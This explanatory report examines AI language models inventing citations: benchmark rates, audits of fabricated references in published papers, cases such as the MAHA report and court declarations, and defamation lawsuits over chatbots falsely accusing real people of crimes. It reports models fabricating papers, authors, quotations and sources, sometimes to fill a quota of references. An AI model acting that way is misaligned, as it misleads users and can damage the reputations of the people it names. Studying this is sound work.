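*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* puts doubtful references in a separate category, "unresolved". The researchers gave four models 144 questions and asked for an academic paragraph with references, under five sets of instructions. Software labelled each of the 17,443 references as existing, fabricated or unresolved. Under the plainest instructions, it labelled 38.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's references as existing, 15.7 percent as fabricated and 46.2 percent as unresolved.

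The unresolved category is large enough to matter. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained doubtful. If that sample is typical, Claude Sonnet invented about 37 percent of its references, more than twice the figure in the "fabricated" column. The study's headline result is that the software could confirm no more than 47.5 percent of any model's references, whatever the instructions. The other 52.5 percent cannot all be assumed to be inventions.

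### Why the rates spread so widely

The pass mark explains some of the spread, and the date of the works requested explains much more. One version of the test in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* limited the models to papers from a recent period, typically five years long and always ending in 2025. Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 23.5 to 1.9 percent. Yet at most 2.6 percent of any model's references were dated outside the period. The models supplied references with acceptable years whether or not they could produce real papers from that period, so a user who checked only the dates would not have noticed the problem.

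Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted references by the year printed in them: 27.6 percent of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8 percent of those dated 2025. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asking for "recent and influential" work instead of "seminal and foundational" work raised the rate of invented references by 19 percentage points, and all ten models did worse. Recent papers, which people often want help finding, have few or no mentions in the training text.

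The rate also varies by subject. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average ranged from 29 percent for research on computation and language to 80 percent for research on digital libraries. DeepSeek, the best model overall, failed on only 2.6 percent of its references in computer vision, but on 52.5 percent in the catch-all category for other computer science. In the cross-model audit, the rate was 27 percent in artificial intelligence and 50 percent in structural engineering, where more of the literature requires a subscription. Good results in a popular field are therefore little reason to trust the same model in a specialised one. That could matter when a court asks whether a user's confidence was reasonable.

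A request for more references can produce a higher share of confirmed ones. When the request changed from a paragraph with five references to a survey of approaches with eight, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose from 38.1 to 47.5 percent, while that of the small model Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 9.0 to 2.0 percent. A plausible reason is that a broad survey lets a model choose the papers it can recall most accurately, which helps only if it can recall enough of them.

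Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, looked more directly at how strictly prompts demand citations. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The documents had more invalid or inconsistent references when prompts demanded citations more strictly, and more unsupported claims when prompts made no such demands. Telling a model to "cite a source for everything" may therefore replace unsupported claims with faulty references. The sample, an average of nine documents per system, is too small to estimate the size of this effect reliably.

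GPT-5 invented 50.9 percent of its references in Xu and colleagues' test, while the smaller GPT-5-mini invented 11.4 percent in the cross-model audit. The smaller model is unlikely to recall the literature that much better. One difference is that GPT-5 had a quota of references to fill. GPT-5-mini returned only 3,555 references in the audit, while most of the other models returned between 6,800 and 9,000 for the same prompts. A model that stops when it can recall no more papers will look far more accurate than one that has to keep going, even if both can recall the same papers. When the audit's prompts did not ask for references, none of the 3,030 replies contained any.

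Newer versions do not always invent fewer references. The audit's rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini, but the rate for Anthropic's small models rose from 48.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent for Haiku 4.5. With the lower pass mark, both changes are smaller but in the same direction. All the models in these tests are older than the leading models of late 2026, so their rates help show what affects invention but are a poor guide to how often today's best models invent references.

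A simple precaution is to ask several models. In the audit, titles produced by only one model matched a real work 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for titles produced by three or more. Asking a model whether a reference is real works badly. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to judge, with search switched on, and the average score was 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

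### What search changes

Tests that have models cite from memory may overstate the problem for people whose assistants can search the web. In an informal trial reported in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce a completely invented reference and never succeeded, although it regularly gave wrong authors and invalid DOIs. That result is far below the 50.9 percent that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

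Xu and colleagues also ran their test with search enabled and found no consistent improvement. This is weak evidence that search doesn't help, because they accessed the models through an intermediary service whose settings may not have turned on the developers' own search tools.

Rao and Callison-Burch provide better evidence because they used those tools directly. Every paper in their test was real, so it measures corrupted references and cannot show how often a model invents a paper. The models got 92.7 percent of the details right for famous papers, 82.0 percent for little-cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. These differences show how much the models still rely on memory, since a paper's fame would hardly matter if they relied only on search.

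The gap varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.4 percent on famous papers to 54.7 percent on recent ones, while Gemini 3 Flash dropped only from 93.1 to 83.4 percent. Page numbers had the largest drop, 52 points for the three models together.

Models with search usually cite web addresses, which can also be invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the addresses that ten systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. They tried to open each address and, if it failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a failed address as a dead link if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the addresses counted as hallucinated may have existed.

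By this measure, the systems invented between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of their addresses. The eight models with ordinary search had a combined rate of 4.8 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The agents' higher rate was due to Google's agent, which invented 13.3 percent of its addresses and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' total, citing 113 per question. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, which is below the combined rate for ordinary search.

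For four of the OpenAI models with ordinary search, the archive had no record of any of the dead addresses. The Claude models and OpenAI's agent gave a mixture of dead addresses, many of which had once led to real pages. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the Claude models and the agent were retrieving pages, sometimes from an out-of-date index, and that the four OpenAI models may have been generating addresses without retrieving them. They couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the systems' internals.

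Search should help most in law, since publishers hold nearly complete databases of cases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that search such databases before answering, and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of answers. This range is not comparable to the figures for invented references, because it counts whole answers, and an answer could fail by misstating the law or by citing a real case that did not support it. Search can make invented cases rare, but a lawyer may still get a wrong answer that cites a real case.

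A separate check after the model has answered works well, at least for web addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that reports whether an address opens and whether the archive has a copy, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses, mostly because websites block automated visitors, but a check with an ordinary browser suggested that the great majority of those were fine.

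The model has to be good enough to use the program's results. In an earlier trial, the small model GPT-5-nano called the program and then proposed the same dead links again, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction.

For bibliographic records, Rao and Callison-Burch fetched the official entry from a database and had the model revise its own version to match it. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8 percent of the details that had been right. The address checker is 83 lines of code, and anyone can download it. A deployer offering a research product without a check like these would have trouble arguing that the precaution was too expensive.

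### Counting inventions in published papers

A person normally handles a model's references before they appear in a paper, and may look up or delete suspicious ones. Tests leave out this step, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, treated test results as an upper limit on the problem and searched for invented references in actual papers. They gathered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three are preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, from which they took a 10 percent sample of papers since 2020.

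The researchers first searched for each cited title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 percent of them. The remaining 4.9 percent included many web pages, news articles and other items that the index wouldn't be expected to contain. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, identified these, and excluding them left 2.33 percent unmatched. The model then cleaned up titles that the software had misread, and a second search reduced the figure to 1.54 percent. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

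Some references still had no match, but many of these were not invented. A title may contain a formatting error, or a real work may be missing from every index. Zhao and colleagues estimated how many were invented without classifying each one. The share of unmatched references had been fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they treated that level as normal error and counted the rise above it as invention. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a similar way, by comparing deaths in an epidemic with the number in normal years, without needing a cause for each death.

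The estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data, are these:

| Collection | References examined, 2020–2025 | Invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, which has a low rate of invented references but a very large number of papers.

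These rates are much lower than the 20 or 50 percent found in tests, but both can be true. If models invent one in five of the references they supply, and authors copied 2 percent of arXiv's references from models without checking them, about 0.4 percent of arXiv's references would be invented. If authors check some of what they copy, the share that comes from models must be larger to produce the same rate. The audit cannot separate these possibilities because it covers only the references that remained in the papers.

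There is good circumstantial evidence that language models caused the excess in the literature as a whole. The timing fits, with the steepest rise starting in mid-2024. arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds across individual papers. But this evidence doesn't apply to any particular author, and the method can't identify which of the unmatched references in a given paper a machine invented. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise the count.

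The estimate may also be too low. The study matched only titles and allowed small differences, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors passes. A title also passes if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even when no copy of the work can be found, so the study counts an invented reference as valid once enough people have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which have citations but no publication behind them.

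Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references have no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half have no match rose by only 0.1. This looks like the result of many people each accepting a few suggestions from a model without looking them up. A handful of fraudulent authors could not have produced this pattern.

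Existing checks stop some invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and 2.2 percent of the references in them were invented by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not check reference lists, so they presumably rejected these papers for other faults. An estimated 78.8 percent of invented references still got through moderation. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their later journal versions, and 85.3 percent of the apparent inventions remained. Some of those may have been real references that the matching process failed to find, which an editor would have had no reason to remove, so the figure may slightly overstate how many inventions journals miss.

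Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers helps explain why so many invented references get published. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77 percent did not check references thoroughly and 80 percent had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 41.5 percent admitted to pasting in bibliographic entries without checking them. Most respondents (91.5 percent) said authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, while 2.1 percent named the developers of AI tools. The sample is small, and people tend to flatter themselves in surveys, but the results suggest that researchers place the fault with the user even though many of them don't check references themselves.

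### A much lower count from medical journals

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University. They examined 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist in 2023. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277.

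Topaz's team found growth similar to that found by Zhao and colleagues, but a far lower rate of invented references. At the end of 2025, the team counted 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. It had checked about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly one reference in 7,600. Zhao and colleagues estimated about one in 370 for the same archive a few months earlier, about twenty times the rate.

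Most of the difference probably comes from where each team started. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz's team looked up the record for a reference's identifier and compared it with what the paper had cited. If the two didn't match, and several filters didn't rule out the mismatch, the team searched for the cited title in four databases. It classed the reference as an error if the title appeared under another identifier, and as a fabrication if the title appeared in none of them.

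This procedure requires an identifier, so the audit left out references without one from PubMed, a limitation that Practical Neurology notes. That left 97.1 million of the 126 million references. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so an invented reference could be counted only if it carried another work's identifier or one that matched no work. The audit therefore excluded invented references with no identifier, which may well be most invented references.

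Topaz's team listed particular references that almost certainly do not exist. About nine in ten of the references they flagged were invented (a precision of 91 percent), but they did not estimate how many they had missed. Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of invented references but could not identify which ones were invented. A journal deciding whether to retract a paper needs a list like the first, while an estimate like the second is more useful for judging how common the problem is. The figure of one in 277 papers is best read as a minimum.

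Neither team could observe how a reference was written. Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as another possible source. In one surgical journal, the same two authors were involved in 11 papers with 15 invented references on topics such as gene editing and nanovaccines. Changes in which journals the archive indexes may also have contributed. Still, CIDRAP reports that 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, which fits careless use of a model better than wholesale fraud.

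Of the 30 references checked in one 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 were invented. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic and was attributed to real urologists. The rate of invented references was 57 percent higher in review articles, which doctors rely on to summarize the evidence, than in other papers. By the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

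### Conferences and arXiv's response

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 of them, which 16 research assistants reviewed over about a month. More than half (1,301) were real works that the software had failed to find, and another 490 were websites and similar sources. That left 739 bad references, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious errors in the details.

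At least one bad reference appeared in 1.61 percent of the papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024. An untraceable reference does not prove that someone used a language model. A security paper from 2022, published before OpenAI released ChatGPT, cites a system called "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a conference that never included it.

Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no untraceable or substantially rephrased cited titles in 2021, but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no authors disclosed using it for citations. In one paper, whose authors had disclosed only grammatical edits, a genuine reference contained a web address with a tag showing that it had come from ChatGPT.

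They also cite GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, which reported finding invented references that reviewers had not flagged in 50 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It also reported more than 100 invented references in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another large AI conference.

arXiv has responded by tightening its policy, and The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that it has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reads the policy as aimed mainly at references to works that do not exist, as opposed to small slips such as a year that is off by one, which often come from faulty database records. A rule of that kind does not reach miscitation, which none of these audits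 measured either.

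## Fictitious work attributed to real people

Invented references often name real researchers. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, take apart one that a model produced for a study in 2025. It credits J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", published in 2022. The paper doesn't exist, but most parts of the reference have some basis in fact:

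| Part of the reference | Basis in fact |
|---|---|
| First author | Has published on single-session treatments for teenagers |
| Co-authors | Have published with the first author |
| Title | Shares words with the authors' real papers |
| *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 18, 351–378 | Real journal, and the volume and pages are plausible for 2022 |
| DOI | Starts like the journal's other DOIs but leads nowhere |

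Most readers judge a reference by what they recognise in it. A psychologist might know that Schleider works on short treatments and that the journal publishes reviews of this kind. Looking up the author or the journal therefore seems to confirm the reference, but searching for the title or opening the DOI shows that the paper doesn't exist. Some knowledge of the field may even make the reference more convincing, unless the reader knows the authors' work well enough to notice that they never wrote this paper.

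### Whom invented references credit

Zhao and colleagues, who estimated how many invented references reach published papers, also asked who gets the credit for them. They tried to link each author name in arXiv papers' references to the profile of an existing author. Since many scientists share a name, they accepted a link only if the citing paper was close in subject to that author's work. They then compared the references likely to be invented with real ones from the same month and field.

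Names in invented references were 22.2 percent less likely to match an existing author, so models often make up the author along with the title. Names that did match tended to belong to prominent authors, who had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than authors named in comparable real references.

The people credited in invented references were also more often men. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points (7.6 percent) higher than in real references, which implies about 91 percent in invented references and about 84 percent in real ones. Zhao and colleagues call this result "suggestive", a weaker word than they use for their findings on prominence.

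The invented author lists are also shorter than real ones, and their order is less realistic. In many fields the senior researcher is listed last, but this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in invented references. Models apparently learn which names belong to a subject better than the order in which they would be listed.

The bias towards prominent authors most likely arises because their names appear more often in the training text. A familiar name can also make a model more likely to answer, as in the Karpathy error. The matching method may exaggerate the effect somewhat. A prolific author's papers cover more subjects, so a reference to a made-up "J. Wang" is more likely to be close in subject to one of them.

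Many people who cite these works are newcomers. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62.1 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The real references in the same papers also lean towards productive and highly cited authors. Since real references far outnumber invented ones, most of any shift in credit probably happens through works that exist, so there is no false reference to correct.

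### Five cases

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, works on detecting fabricated papers. Early in 2026 he received a Google Scholar alert that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, which surprised him because he has little to do with dentistry. According to Naddaf and Quill, the cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint.

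This was a corrupted reference, since the preprint exists. Cabanac reported it in January on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published papers, and the journal corrected it in March. Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, said that ChatGPT had helped find possible references and that the authors had checked them all. He said this reference came from a model's suggestion, got into the draft by accident and did not affect the conclusions.

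In May 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health cited a paper on anxiety in adolescents and listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as its first author. Keyes learned of this from reporters. In NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, she confirmed that she researches the topic but had not written the paper. The reference gave a DOI that did not work and a real issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* that does not contain the article.

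Harold Farber, a lung specialist, denied writing a paper on the overprescription of asthma drugs that the same report credited to him. Robert Findling's university said he had not written another paper listed under his name. The report also contained corrupted references and cited real work incorrectly. It gave the wrong journal for Mariana Figueiro's study on screens and sleep, and described her subjects as children when they were college students.

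NOTUS counted seven sources in the MAHA report that did not seem to exist. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counted four nonexistent titles and three real articles whose findings the report misdescribed. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and did not say whether anyone had used AI. Several of the report's web addresses contained "oaicite", a tag that ChatGPT users have found in its output, which is some evidence that someone had.

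The government replaced the invented references within days. A real survey report supported the claim attached to Keyes's supposed paper, that 20 to 25 percent of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms; the report gave 21 percent. But no replacement supported the claim attached to Farber's name, that 25 to 40 percent of mild asthma cases are overprescribed, and the government deleted the figures. An invented reference therefore does not reliably show whether the claim is false, and someone has to check the claim separately.

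The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, read the published report in 2025 and found that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book that did not exist. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a judge in a real case and misspelled her name. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

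The other two cases involve expert evidence. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The opposing lawyers noticed that the declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had drafted it with GPT-4o, which had apparently filled in the places where he meant to add citations later. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and did not let the state file a corrected one. She reasoned that even an innocent mistake had put false citations in a statement made under penalty of perjury.

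In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing the developer of Claude over song lyrics. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, cited an article from *The American Statistician* in a declaration. The link led to a real article, and the journal and year were correct, but the title and authors were wrong. The publishers' lawyer discovered this by contacting one of the supposed authors and the journal. Anthropic's lawyers explained that they had asked Claude to format the reference. In May 2025 the court struck out the paragraph that relied on it and found that the error reduced the credibility of the whole declaration. The reference was a corrupted citation of a real article, but the publishers' lawyer had called it a complete fabrication, and anyone who searched only for the title would have reached the same conclusion.

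In all five cases, someone other than the people who signed the document found the error. Cabanac received an automatic alert, Keyes heard from a reporter by phone, and the litigants' opponents had a strong interest in checking. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, reports that its co-founder, Ivan Oransky, was named as the author of an invented reference. A less visible researcher might never find out about such a reference.

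### Can a respectable paper defame its supposed author?

A person who objects to a false statement about himself will probably think first of defamation, the tort that protects reputation. In the United States, its requirements vary by state. In Delaware, for example, the claimant must show a defamatory statement that refers to him, "publication" (a third person received the statement and understood its defamatory character), and injury.

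A statement is defamatory if it lowers a person in the opinion of others. Crediting an epidemiologist with another article in *JAMA Pediatrics* is more likely to raise their reputation. English law also requires actual or likely serious harm to reputation, under the Defamation Act 2013. Most defamation claims over invented references would therefore fail before a court considered whether anyone was at fault.

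There are exceptions, because a false attribution can make an expert look incompetent. In *Ben-Oliel v. Press Publishing Co.* (1929), a newspaper printed an article full of mistakes under the name of a lecturer on life in Palestine. New York's highest court let her sue, because readers who knew the subject would think her ignorant. Farber's case comes closest. He had done a real study of one insurance programme in Texas, and he called the claim attributed to him "clearly an overgeneralization" of its findings. If other lung specialists believed he had made it, they might think less of him. But a bare title in a footnote gives them much less to judge him by than a whole article.

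Even if a reference were defamatory, some of these people would have nobody to sue. The US government has not waived its immunity from libel claims, so Keyes and Farber could not bring a libel claim against it. American courts also generally protect witnesses from defamation suits over relevant statements in their evidence, which covers the declarations by Hancock and Chen. Some states recognise a separate claim for placing a person in a false light, but the falsehood must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, which is rarely true of a fictitious journal article.

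### Fault in a statement that nobody composed

The process that makes language models attribute papers to people who did not write them can also produce false claims that real people committed crimes. A false accusation of embezzlement or murder is plainly defamatory, so the legal dispute is then about whether the defendant was at fault.

In American defamation law, the degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to prove that the defendant was negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The term does not refer to spite. Actual malice must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than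 not.

The prominent scholars whom models tend to name aren't automatically public figures. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a scientist with federal research grants was not a public figure. A researcher who campaigns on a public controversy could be considered one, at least for statements about that controversy.

These rules assume that a person wrote the statement or decided to print it. If a user copies an accusation generated by a model into an article, a court can consider what the user knew and checked. But when the accusation appears only in a chatbot's reply, nobody at the developer has read it before the recipient does. The law does not recognise knowledge or recklessness in a model, so a claimant has to find fault in how people designed the system or responded to a complaint.

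In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court became the first in America to decide such a claim on evidence. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT generated a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters had no part in that lawsuit. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

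The court gave several reasons, any of which would have been enough. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, Riehl had received a reply that ChatGPT could not open the document, and he soon established that the accusation was untrue. The court also found that Walters had suffered no recoverable damage, since Riehl was the only recipient and did not believe the statement.

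On negligence, Walters argued in effect that a careful company would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. The court said this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability. Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, while OpenAI had offered expert evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. On actual malice, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that this reply would probably be false. OpenAI's knowledge that its model sometimes hallucinated was not enough.

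The last point is persuasive, because a publisher who knows that one article in a hundred contains a mistake does not know which one, and American law does not treat him as reckless about all of them. The finding on negligence is narrower, because it depended on what Walters failed to prove. A court might decide differently if a claimant identified an affordable precaution that the developer had skipped, or if the person who received the reply had no reason to doubt it.

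### The American suits in 2026

Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is trying to use complaints to prove that Google was at fault. He alleges that its chatbots made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault and claims that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and pleaded guilty over a shooting. Google does not contend that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

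For this stage of the case, the parties agree that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to show actual malice. He complained publicly in 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and wrote to the company in July and August 2025. Google's legal department received both letters before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the people responsible knew the system was producing these falsehoods and did not correct them, Starbuck could argue that somebody at Google had the knowledge that was missing in *Walters*.

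When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant has to show that the individuals responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Knowledge scattered around the company does not count. Google argued that its legal department was the wrong place to complain, but Adams was not convinced, because a team manages such a system and there is almost no case law on who in the team is responsible.

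The other difficulty is that a model can produce a different accusation each time, whereas a newspaper that ignores a complaint and reprints its article repeats a sentence it has reason to doubt. A letter about an invented assault does not give Google reason to expect an invented shooting. Adams had not seen the letters, but she accepted that they might have covered the same 22 statements. That could be true only if the chatbots had made similar statements earlier.

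Starbuck also alleges that the chatbots made up sources for their claims. Courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice, and Adams counted this allegation in Starbuck's favour. The inference makes sense for a human reporter, because a person who invents a source knows it is invented. But a model produces false sources by the same process as correct ones, so an invented source is much weaker evidence that anyone at Google intended or knew of a falsehood.

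Some of Starbuck's other evidence came from the chatbots. One produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and he alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Google objected that he was calling the system unreliable while relying on its output. Adams allowed both allegations because a Delaware court at this stage asks only whether a claim is possible. The user count is very precise but has no record behind it, as one would expect of a hallucination, and Starbuck will need Google's records to support it.

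The ruling is therefore a much smaller defeat for Google than it sounds. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide whether it can. She distinguished *Walters* mainly because that court had evidence about the warnings and their recipient, and she had none. She also noted that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement, whereas Georgia law does on Google's reading of *Walters*.

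James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is also suing Google, in federal court in Illinois. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, included the claim that he was serving life without parole "according to Wikipedia". He says that the Wikipedia article did not include this and that the false claims continued until at least late September, long after he complained.

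The clearest allegation of damage comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024 after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Unless the courts treat it as a public figure, it should need to prove only negligence, so its case would test the negligence ruling in *Walters*, the part of that decision that depended most on missing evidence.

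That test has not yet happened. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the deadline for moving it (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The judge did not rule on fault.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often shields American websites from liability for other people's posts. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect a company from liability for content its own AI generates. Google's motion against Starbuck did not rely on Section 230.

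### An injunction without fault

A German court has gone further than any of these American courts, partly because it did not have to find Google at fault. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making certain claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews. When someone searched for the companies' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and unjustified bills. It miscited a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers.

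Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Under German law, a search engine of that kind is responsible only after it learns of an obvious violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the system had written it in its own words and under its own headings, and had asserted a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could also have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anybody. If the statement were not Google's, the publishers would have no one to sue, because no other website had made the claim.

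Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because a reader can understand an overview without opening the links, and these overviews gave no sign that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to check every source. The *Walters* court reached the opposite result on a similar argument, but the facts differed. Riehl had seen warnings and checked the answer, while the Munich court considered a typical user who reads only the answer.

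Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a court can order someone to stop an unlawful interference even if that person was not careless. The publishers did not ask for damages, which would normally have required intent or negligence. The order carries fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected part of the publishers' claim and ordered them to pay 20 percent of the court costs.

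The judgment leaves some uncertainty even about injunctions. The judges suggested that a duty to check an overview might begin only when someone complains. They did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained in February and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. Foo (2026) reports in *Google to challenge German ruling* that Google will appeal. An injunction against specific claims also suits a newspaper better than a language model, which may produce a new falsehood that the injunction does not list.

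### False attribution and inaccurate data

In British law, section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. This right seems well suited to someone credited with a fictitious paper, and the attribution doesn't have to be insulting. In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the politician Alan Clark won against the *Evening Standard* over a spoof diary printed under his name and photograph. The text identified the real writer, but the judge found that this was not prominent enough to stop many readers from being misled. A developer that relies on a small warning under a chat window might face the same objection.

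The section requires a work, and an invented reference usually consists of nothing but a title. Clark's spoof diary, by contrast, existed and was only falsely attributed. English courts have accepted that some newspaper headlines can be literary works, so a claim based on the title alone isn't hopeless, but it would be a considerable stretch. The right fits better when a model writes a whole abstract, essay or poem and attributes it to a real person.

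Whether section 84 requires fault depends on how the work reaches the public. Someone who issues copies of a falsely attributed work infringes the right even if he believed the attribution. But if he communicates the work to the public, for example by putting it online, he infringes only if he knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false. A complaint from the named author would give him such a reason. It is also unclear whether a reply to a single chatbot user reaches "the public".

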